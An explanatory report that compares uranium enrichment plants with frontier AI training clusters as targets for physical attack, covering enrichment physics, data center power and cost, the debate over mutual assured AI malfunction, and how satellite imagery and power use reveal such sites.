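# AI data centers and uranium enrichment plants compared as targets for physical attack

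## Enrichment plants and training clusters: what each one is and does

A uranium enrichment plant increases uranium's share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriched uranium is used in power reactors or, at much higher concentrations of uranium-235, in nuclear weapons. A training cluster is a large group of AI chips networked to train one model. The two have little in common as engineering, but strategists compare them because each is expensive physical infrastructure that a feared technology requires. A state that wants a uranium bomb needs an enrichment plant, and a developer that wants a frontier AI model needs a very large number of working chips. The comparison raises the question of whether a government could delay a rival's AI program by attacking its chips, as governments have tried to delay weapons programs by attacking centrifuges.

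Iran's adversaries have sabotaged and bombed its enrichment plants to keep it from building a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities* reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, judged that the June 13, 2025 strikes on the plant at Natanz may have penetrated the underground facility. In 2026, Iranian missiles and drones struck three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute. Vogt and Kollars expect the far larger AI campuses now under construction to become targets in later wars. Other writers propose sabotage as a standing policy, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would disable any state's bid for AI dominance.

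### Centrifuges, cascades and separative work

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 4% to 5% uranium-235, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a page by the American enrichment company Centrus Energy. Uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use about 90%.

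The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by mass. It first needs the uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two molecules of the gas comes from the uranium (Federation of American Scientists, *Separation Theory*). The molecules have masses of 349 and 352 atomic mass units, a difference of less than 1%.

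A gas centrifuge uses this small difference in mass. Its rotor is a spinning cylinder, one to two meters high and 15 to 20 centimeters across according to La Radioactivité's *A separation process economical in energy, but proliferating*. At high speed, the heavier molecules move to the wall and the lighter ones collect near the center. Pipes draw off two streams, one very slightly richer in uranium-235 and the other slightly poorer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition *Gas centrifuge* explains that the richer stream goes on to the next centrifuge and the poorer one goes back to the previous one.

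One pass through a centrifuge enriches uranium very little, so operators link the machines into cascades. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes a cascade as centrifuges joined by pipes both in series and in parallel. A longer series gives a higher concentration of uranium-235. Each machine can handle only a trickle of gas, so a plant must also run many in parallel at each step to produce a useful quantity. Uranium powers both reactors and bombs, as Oelrich and Barzashka note in *How a Centrifuge Works*, and the same centrifuges can enrich it for either. A plant that can make reactor fuel is already much of the way to making bomb material.

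The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting a plant does. It takes account of three quantities of uranium: the feed that goes in, the product that comes out enriched, and the depleted remainder, which engineers call tails. Each has a value that depends on its concentration *x* of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Separative work is then the product's mass times its value, plus the tails' mass times their value, minus the feed's mass times its value. With masses in kilograms, the result is in SWU. Making one kilogram of reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% uranium-235, with 0.25% left in the tails, takes about nine kilograms of natural uranium and about 7 SWU. The unit measures separation, not electricity, and the electricity needed per SWU varies greatly with the method. According to Centrus Energy, centrifuges need 95% less than gaseous diffusion, the older process.

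According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, Iran had almost 16,900 centrifuges enriching uranium in early 2025, with a combined capacity of about 43,800 SWU a year. Machines that were installed but idle would have brought the total to about 58,800. Each working machine averaged about 2.6 SWU a year, enough for less than half a kilogram of reactor fuel. Commercial plants are much larger. One that China opened near Lanzhou around 2001 had a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, according to the WISE Uranium Project, more than eight times Iran's installed total.

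Thousands of centrifuges can fit in a modest building. Iran secretly built its Fordow plant, originally for about 3,000 machines, and Iran Watch, a project that tracks the country's weapons programs, estimates that they need about 32,000 square feet of floor space, less than half a soccer field. Centrifuges also use fairly little electricity. At 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a typical figure for modern machines, the Lanzhou plant would draw about 3 megawatts (MW).

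The plant's output is even smaller. Compressors draw the enriched gas out of the cascade and pipe it into transport containers inside cooling boxes, where it turns solid. In mid-May 2025, Iran's total stock of enriched uranium was 9,247.6 kilograms, including 408.6 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, according to IAEA figures reported by Al-Monitor (2025). By the eve of the June strikes, the stock enriched to up to 60% had grown to 440.9 kilograms, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium stock grew before Israeli attack, IAEA says*.

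Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is already done by the time it reaches 60%. Natural uranium holds roughly 142 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% holds about 21, and 60% material holds less than one. Because most of the effort comes at low enrichment levels, a few hundred kilograms of 60% material represent years of a plant's output, and trucks can carry that amount away. Five months after the strikes on its centrifuges, Iran was still refusing to let inspectors verify its stock of 60% material, and the stock's whereabouts remained unconfirmed, the Institute for Science and International Security reported.

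### Chips, racks and weights

An AI model consists of numbers called weights, and training is the calculation that sets them. Chips run text or other data through the model, measure its errors, adjust every weight slightly to reduce them, and repeat. Recent frontier models each took around 10^26 calculations, according to Ostrovsky in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, training one such model would take about 400 million years. To finish in a reasonable time, AI companies divide the work among hundreds of thousands of chips.

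A training cluster divides one calculation among many chips. Each chip has to keep exchanging results with the others, so the builders pack the chips tightly and connect them with fast networks. The basic unit is the rack, which the Institute for Progress describes as a cabinet that holds computers, network switches, power supplies and backup batteries. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard rack from Nvidia, the leading chip designer, holds 72 AI chips, is a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. That is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a cluster of 100,000 such chips needs roughly 150 megawatts.

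Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. A liquid coolant absorbs the heat as it runs through metal plates mounted on the chips, then passes it to water, which carries it out of the building to chillers or cooling towers that release it into the air. Power arrives through a substation connected to the grid, and some sites also burn natural gas in their own turbines. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages. The plans for one of the sites Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of these generators.

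A training run produces a file containing the model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a single commercial drive. The file and a stock of enriched uranium are both easy to move and small compared with the facilities that produce them. But the file is also easy to copy and can be stored in any number of places, so an attack on the cluster after the run has ended would leave copies elsewhere intact.

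But the file is useful only when the model runs on chips, often the same kind that trained it, and every user adds to the load. Ostrovsky notes that developers also use many times as much computing power on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. The analogy with enrichment is weaker here, because destroying centrifuges stops new production but leaves the existing stock as useful as before, whereas destroying chips would stop new training and also reduce the use of existing models, by an amount that depends on how many chips the owner has elsewhere.

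### The largest sites in late 2026

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. In late November 2026 it put the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, followed at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. These figures are for "IT power", which covers only the computing equipment. Facility power, the electricity that a whole site can draw, includes cooling and other overheads and is 20% to 50% higher.

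Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives default multipliers for the conversion: 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. With these multipliers, Colossus 2 has a facility power of about 1.7 gigawatts (GW), and New Carlisle and Abilene have about 1.2 GW each. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), one gigawatt can serve around a million American homes. At 1.7 GW, Colossus 2 could draw several hundred times as much power as the Lanzhou enrichment plant.

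All of these figures are estimates, and about four in five of the IT figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They also go out of date quickly. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and listed Colossus 2 at only 946 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

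Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the capital cost of that site so far at $39.3 billion. The estimate uses a general rule of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. By that rule, Colossus 2 would have cost about $47 billion. Georges Besse II, a large commercial enrichment plant in France, cost about €3 billion.

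| | Enrichment plants | Frontier training clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 32,000 square feet of floor for 3,000 centrifuges | 875 acres of land at Abilene |
| Facility power | About 3 MW for 500,000 SWU a year | About 1.2 to 1.7 GW at the three largest sites |
| Cost | About €3 billion for a large commercial plant | Roughly $30 billion to $50 billion at the three largest sites |
| Number of sites | Three declared plants in Iran before the June 2025 strikes | 99 large AI data centers in Epoch AI's database, most of them in the United States |
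| Product | Enriched uranium, in containers | A file of weights, which anyone who holds it can copy |
| Ownership | Mostly states and state-owned companies | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel | Chatbots, coding agents and other services for the public |

Iran's three plants, which Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* lists as two at Natanz and one at Fordow, made up all of its declared enrichment capacity. The 99 data centers in the table belong to many rival owners and hold perhaps 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. Not all of them are strictly training clusters, since an owner can divide a site among many jobs and customers. Most very large clusters sit in one building or in several close together, according to Albergotti's *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (2025), but Project Rainier,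 the Amazon system that includes New Carlisle, spans three states.

The two kinds of site differ more in who owns them than in their machinery. Governments or their state companies built most of the world's enrichment capacity. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* reports that China's Lanzhou plant came out of a 1992 contract between the Chinese and Russian nuclear industries, and that a Brazilian state company, Indústrias Nucleares do Brasil, has built enough capacity to meet 70% of one reactor's needs. Some plants sell their services commercially, but the ones that other states have attacked belonged to governments suspected of wanting a bomb, and few people outside those programs depended on them day to day.

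The five largest AI sites belong to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. Companies like these sell computing to other firms and run services for the public; ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. An attack on a data center can therefore disrupt the many businesses and people who rely on it. This happened on a small scale in the Gulf, where Iran's strikes in retaliation against the United States and Israel damaged Amazon's buildings and disrupted banks and payment platforms that had no part in the war.

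## Three views of how vulnerable frontier compute is

Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers were retaliation in a wider war. A state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI program would have a harder task. It would have to find the chips that mattered, disable them, and keep them disabled long enough to change who gets ahead. Strategists have argued since early 2025 about whether that is possible. Some think that frontier compute is exposed to attack and will stay so. Others think that a determined state could move its computing out of reach. A third view is that an attack would succeed but the victim would rebuild.

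### Exposed: too big to hide or defend

The argument that frontier compute is exposed comes mainly from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either outcome would harm rivals, so they have a strong reason to stop such a project early. The paper concludes that they will do so, and that this prospect will deter states from trying to build superintelligence. It calls the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD),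 the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

MAIM works only if rivals can disable the project, and the argument that they can depends on the physical size of the data centers. Satellites can easily spot frontier training sites, and their owners cannot defend above-ground buildings against a missile attack. Burying them would be slow and very expensive, and rivals would see a huge underground data center as a sign that its owner was making a bid for dominance.

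Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, a sequence of steps that both sides can recognize as increasingly serious. The steps begin with spying on the rival's project, then move to covert sabotage that degrades training runs, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centers. At the top, the conflict spreads to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes will probably be unnecessary, but the possibility matters to their argument because a state that had learned to keep hackers out would still face the threat of missiles.

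They recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer civilians. They also want states to reach understandings not to fortify their AI sites. This second recommendation has a precedent in nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses, partly because each would have felt less safe if the other had become invulnerable. If large AI projects stay visible and vulnerable, no state has to fear that a rival is gaining a lead at sites it can't attack, and none has to strike early out of panic.

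In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), Hendrycks and Khoja answer critics of the original MAIM paper. They repeat that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They add that defending a project against every kind of sabotage would take so much time and effort that the project would become less competitive. They distinguish MAIM, which relies on preemption, from MAD, which relies on retaliation after an attack, and compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program.

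Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next. They note that in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to notice it and intervene.

### Able to escape: hidden, buried or spread out

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy accept that frontier models are currently trained in large data centers, but argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this need not last. A state that feared sabotage could build in secret or underground, or train one model across many sites. A sufficiently motivated military project might put its data centers where they are hard to strike with either missiles or cyberattacks. A would-be attacker who doubted that the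 attack would work could not make a convincing threat, and the AI project would continue.

More broadly, they argue that MAIM lacks what made MAD work. They list seven features of nuclear deterrence, including a clear red line, visible warning of an attack, certainty about who launched it, and forces that survive to hit back. They judge that MAIM lacks four of these and may lack the other three. For example, nobody could mistake a nuclear launch for normal activity, but a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to seem worth a war. China's leaders might also choose to risk American dominance rather than launch a missile strike on an American data center, because the strike might lead to nuclear war.

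Wildeford and Delaney suggest that if the United States rejected MAIM, it could harden its AI projects, keep rivals uncertain about the projects' progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

A reader who defends MAIM in the comments under the article concedes much of this. The reader accepts that a state that wanted to get out of MAIM would have several attractive options, including hardening, dispersal, concealment and threatening all-out retaliation, which the reader calls "effective hardening". The reader argues that states should work to keep their AI projects vulnerable even as the technology changes. They might agree to keep their compute centralized, and a state could threaten to attack any rival that tried to build a large underground data center. This is a weaker claim than saying that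 frontier compute is exposed by nature, because the exposure would depend partly on policy and would last only as long as governments wanted it to or could force it on each other.

Doubts about the nuclear analogy go back to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary that the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published in the same month as the MAIM proposal. It warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr has since summarized its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that each side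 would feel pressure to move first because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could prevent the attack.

The number of targets depends on what the attacker is trying to stop. Crippling the whole US industry would mean attacking dozens of large data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary commercial services and leave the services alone. A single project might depend on only a few sites, but the attacker would need much better intelligence to know which sites those are and what their owner is doing with them.

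Mazarr also disputes that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden leap. He expects it to emerge through many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so no single advance will give one state an absolute advantage. An attacker would then have no obvious moment to strike. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that the United States make such an attack harder by concealing, dispersing, hardening and actively defending its AI infrastructure. This is nearly the opposite of an understanding not to fortify. Both sides appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize mutual vulnerability, while Mazarr emphasizes that each superpower had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike, which removed the incentive to launch one.

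Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), takes a similar approach. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the path to advanced AI, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race.

A project whose buildings are in plain view might also escape attack if rivals misjudge what is going on inside. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Outsiders can most easily track chips, computing power and data centers, but Arnold considers these unreliable proxies for progress toward superintelligence. New algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could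 matter as much. His example is the R1 model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American companies did on frontier models and had needed much less infrastructure, and the result surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Poor proxies can mislead in either direction. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and launch a sabotage campaign, when China was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing until it was too late. Arnold thinks the pace of progress makes both errors more likely, because a breakthrough could come and go before a rival understood it. Frontier development is also scattered across at least a dozen American labs, some of which work at several sites. More aggressive spying would help,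 but it would also raise tensions, because spies who monitor a rival's progress can also steal the means to catch up.

After the first Soviet nuclear test, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, which gave Washington physical evidence of the test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that no equivalent evidence will exist when someone first deploys a superintelligence. Inspectors could also measure how close Iran's uranium was to weapons grade, but AI has no agreed measurement of that kind.

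Sarah Kreps, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), agrees that AI lacks visible indicators such as missile counts. Developers' most important advances are in data, private code and private clusters, and code is easy to copy or conceal. But Kreps thinks tracking compute and energy use could help verify what a developer is doing. These points are compatible because a rival may be able to see that a site exists and how much electricity it uses without knowing whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

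Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but they reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. In their view, inspections and other transparency measures would reduce the dangers, but states will agree to them only if they face a credible threat of sabotage. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. They add that MAIM doesn't require certainty about who carried out an attack, because sabotage sets a project back whether or not the victim can identify the saboteur.

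### Destructible but replaceable

Even if the attacker finds the right site and destroys it, the loss could be temporary. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner can rebuild a destroyed data center and move training to another one in the meantime. The company's research results, most of its experts and copies of the weights could survive the strike, and chip factories would keep producing unless the attacker hit those too. On this reasoning, a strike delays the owner, and the length of the delay depends on how many spare chips the owner has and how quickly it can get more.

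This weakens the threat as a deterrent, even if the weapons work perfectly. As Hendrycks and Khoja report, Rehman and colleagues argued that a state that gave up its AI program to avoid an attack would lose about as much as one that was attacked, since both would lose the program. The state might as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. If it can rebuild, it has even less reason to give up, because giving up would end the program for good, while an attack would only delay it and make the state pay for new equipment.

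David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, approaches the problem using deterrence theory. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including that the threatened harm must exceed what the other side could gain by defying the threat. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do enough harm to deter a dedicated rival. A government that expected superintelligence to make it the world's dominant power might be willing to spend tens of billions of dollars again to rebuild a large site.

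Whether it is worth delaying a rival depends on how far apart the two are. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. With a gap that small, a strike that delayed the leader by a year could put the attacker in front, if the leader did not retaliate against the attacker's data centers. An attacker five years behind would gain much less from the same strike, unless it could use the year to negotiate.

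MAIM's defenders have negotiation in mind. Hendrycks and Khoja want to hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a system that they can verify. They argue that threats are useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. Such a rival would have to divert resources from research to hardening, and it might choose safer methods if sabotage were clearly tied to the most dangerous ones. If it ignored every warning and fortified its sites anyway, other states would have strong evidence of its intentions. An attacker could also strike again, since a rebuilt data center would be as conspicuous as the original. But each new attack would be another act of war against a country with more reason to retaliate and more experience with concealment.

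In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the sequence, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China expects this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the probability that threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months.

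Delaney's definition of the second step, though, already includes the six-month delay. The first two steps alone give a 42% chance of that delay, and the 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also gives way. The difference is the chance that the attacks delay the United States by at least six months but it carries on anyway, which is the outcome to expect if frontier compute is replaceable. All three numbers are Delaney's personal judgments, and he lists serious arguments on each side of every step. On the last step, for instance, he notes that American developers might continue in underground data centers or with distributed training, but also that compute is currently very centralized and relatively easy to destroy.

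### Where the views part

Much of this argument is about what governments would dare to do, which studying buildings and chips cannot settle. The rest depends on six points about the physical world, and evidence from enrichment plants is relevant to most of them.

| Point | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility: can outsiders see a frontier site and tell what it is for? | Exposed | Able to escape |
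| Concealment: could a state that tried to hide such a site succeed? | Able to escape | Exposed |
| Burial: could a state bury or reinforce one without falling far behind? | Able to escape | Exposed |
| Strike damage: would a successful strike put the site out of action for long? | Exposed, or replaceable if the owner can get other chips | Able to escape |
| Dispersal: can developers spread frontier training over many sites? | Able to escape | Exposed |
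| Replacement: could the owner restore the lost capacity quickly? | Replaceable | Exposed |

Anyone who thinks that frontier compute is exposed has the heavier burden of proof. They have to be right about nearly every row, because a state needs only one workable way to hide, bury or disperse its chips. However, that method also has to be fast and cheap enough to use in a race. A state that spent three years digging to protect its chips might lose its lead in that time.

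## What power, cooling and construction reveal from outside

Any large industrial plant needs land, buildings, electricity and a way to release the resulting heat, all of which outsiders can observe. In 1949 Henry Lowenhaupt, who analyzed the Soviet nuclear program for American intelligence, tried to persuade the US government to photograph it from a bomber. The crew would have flown from Iran over the Urals and ditched beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. Secretary of State Dean Acheson refused permission. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt lists what good pictures of a uranium plant could have revealed, including its size, electricity use, cooling water use and any new construction. Analysts who study satellite images of AI data centers look for much the same things.

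### Gaseous diffusion and the Urals power grid

Early enrichment plants were enormous because each step enriched the uranium only slightly. In gaseous diffusion, compressors force uranium hexafluoride through membranes. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they hit the membrane more often and slightly more of them get through. After one step, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is at most 0.4% higher in the richer stream than in the poorer one. With a centrifuge it is 20% to 50% higher, according to Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp in Physics Today (2008). A diffusion plant therefore has to pass the gas through thousands of steps and compress it again after each one.

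The United States built its first large diffusion plant, K-25, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War. It enclosed 44 acres under a single roof and employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, writes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that by 1945 the plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. No other part of the country could have supplied enough power, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*. Yet K-25 could make enough material for only about 20 weapons a year, according to a 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare.

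The output of such a plant is proportional to the power it uses, so the CIA could estimate how much bomb material the Soviet Union was making if it learned how much electricity went to the plants. To keep this secret, the Soviet government censored everything published about electric power in the Urals and restricted travel there. But in August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of power around Boston, noticed a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room for the Urals grid, with a diagram of the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and the meters.

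Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Reeves worked out what the diagram represented. He recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm from the pattern of its transmission lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal. He could then identify other stations by counting their generators, because a British delegation had visited two of them and reported eight at one and five at the other. He used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returning prisoners of war, about 25 local photographs and a few pictures from balloons that had drifted across the region. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of a new line to Sverdlovsk as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and got only as far as Verkh-Neyvinsk, where the Soviet Union had a diffusion plant.

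In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant received 1,000 megawatts (MW), plus or minus 15%, about half as much as Oak Ridge. Three months later a U-2 spy plane photographed the site, and the pictures showed that the estimate was about 10% too high. The plant was therefore drawing roughly 900 MW, close to what the largest AI sites can draw today.

However, Reeves did not have to find the plant, because he was measuring the power going to sites that the CIA already knew about or suspected. He also could not tell from the power alone what a site did. For example, he found that up to 100 MW went to an unidentified complex farther north, which later turned out to make and store nuclear weapons.

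Soviet officials worried about heat as well as electricity. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of their bomb project, objected to the proposed location of the first plutonium complex because its cooling towers would give off clouds of steam, especially in winter. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes his letter proposing a site beside a lake, where the water could absorb the heat without towers. The government moved the complex there. Kurchatov accepted that the lake might help enemy pilots find their way, but noted that the area had many lakes of similar shape.

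### How centrifuges removed these signatures

By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp writes that such a plant would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

The amount of enrichment work a weapon requires explains why one generator is enough. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates that enriching natural uranium to 93% takes 202 SWU per kilogram of product. An implosion weapon, which uses explosives to squeeze its uranium together, needs about 25 kilograms, or roughly 5,000 SWU. The simpler gun-type design needs about twice as much. Iran Watch estimates less, about 19,500 SWU for five weapons, or 3,900 each.

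Modern centrifuges use 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU, according to the World Nuclear Association. At that rate, enriching the uranium for one weapon takes 250,000 kWh. Spread over a year, that is an average of about 29 kilowatts, less than a third of what a single rack of Nvidia's AI chips uses.

Diffusion uses about 2,400 kWh per SWU, according to Bernstein (2001), *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*. At that rate, the same uranium would take 12,000 MWh, or about 1.4 MW on average. World Nuclear University (2025) puts the upper end for diffusion plants at 3,000 kWh per SWU, which would raise the average to 1.7 MW.

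Real centrifuge plants need more than 29 kW because they also run supporting equipment and many use older machines. Estimates for the machines themselves also differ. Holdren gives 100 to 150 kWh per SWU for modern commercial centrifuges, at least twice the World Nuclear Association's figure. Bernstein wrote in 2001 that a centrifuge plant used about a tenth as much energy as a diffusion plant of the same capacity, which would be 240 kWh per SWU. The table shows the power draw each figure implies for a plant that makes 5,000 SWU a year, compared with an AI cluster that draws one gigawatt (GW).

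| Method | Energy per SWU | Energy for one weapon | Average power over a year | Power of a 1 GW cluster, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges, World Nuclear Association | 50 kWh | 250 MWh | 29 kW | 35,000 |
| Centrifuges, Holdren | 100 to 150 kWh | 500 to 750 MWh | 57 to 86 kW | 12,000 to 18,000 |
| Centrifuges, Bernstein | 240 kWh | 1,200 MWh | 137 kW | 7,300 |
| Gaseous diffusion, Bernstein | 2,400 kWh | 12,000 MWh | 1.4 MW | 730 |

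The table compares a very small weapons program with a very large AI site, but even the whole enrichment industry would draw less power than one such site. The World Nuclear Association put the world's capacity in 2022 at 61.5 million SWU a year, and every plant now operating uses centrifuges. At 50 kWh per SWU, that capacity would draw about 350 MW. At Holdren's upper figure, it would draw just over 1 GW, still less than the New Carlisle or Abilene data center can draw alone.

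A centrifuge plant also gives off little heat for its size. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that a typical one uses about 160 watts per square meter, roughly as much as an average food services facility, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. They conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect a centrifuge plant, and note that it can look like any other industrial building.

Little uranium gas escapes from an enrichment plant, because most of the pipes operate below atmospheric pressure. Wood and colleagues judge that nobody could detect the leaks from more than a few kilometers away, so an inspector would already need to know where to look. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking instead for the plants that turn uranium into gas for the centrifuges. Any gas that leaks from them reacts with moisture in the air and forms a dust that only uranium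 processing produces. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp describes how cheap, solar-powered boxes might be placed across a country to draw in air and test it for this dust. If a box detected any, inspectors could use weather records to trace it back to a few buildings or city blocks.

Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reported that no robust environmental detection system was in use anywhere. He blamed high costs, inadequate detectors, uncertainty about the signals and the ease of countermeasures. He told MIT News that traditional intelligence had provided the most powerful insights into Iran's nuclear program. Non-government sources, for instance, revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002.

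### Estimating a data center's power from its cooling

A large AI data center draws about as much power as an old gaseous diffusion plant and has to get rid of about as much heat. Uranium enrichment lost these signatures when centrifuges replaced diffusion. Epoch AI uses a data center's cooling equipment to estimate how much computing the site can do.

Analysts look for three features in satellite images. Cooling units stand around the buildings or on the roofs, because equipment small enough to fit indoors can't remove all the heat from the chips. Backup generators stand in rows beside the buildings, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Warehouses and factories may have one or two of these, but all three together point to a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a building of similar size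 surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

The analysts then count the cooling units and measure them. A statistical model, which Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates each unit's capacity from its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas convert the result to power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

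Facility power = IT power × peak ratio of facility power to IT power

The first formula divides by an overhead factor because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The ratio in the second formula is typically about 1.3, according to Epoch AI.

At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Using the model, they estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the same building implies a capacity of about 212 MW.

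Epoch AI checks its estimates against as many other sources as it can find. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators and sometimes the number of buildings planned. Companies also publish figures for power or chips. For each building at the Abilene site, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

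The specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, because the same equipment can run at different settings. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. Even a twofold error would not make a gigawatt site look like an ordinary data center, but it could easily change which of two sites ranked first.

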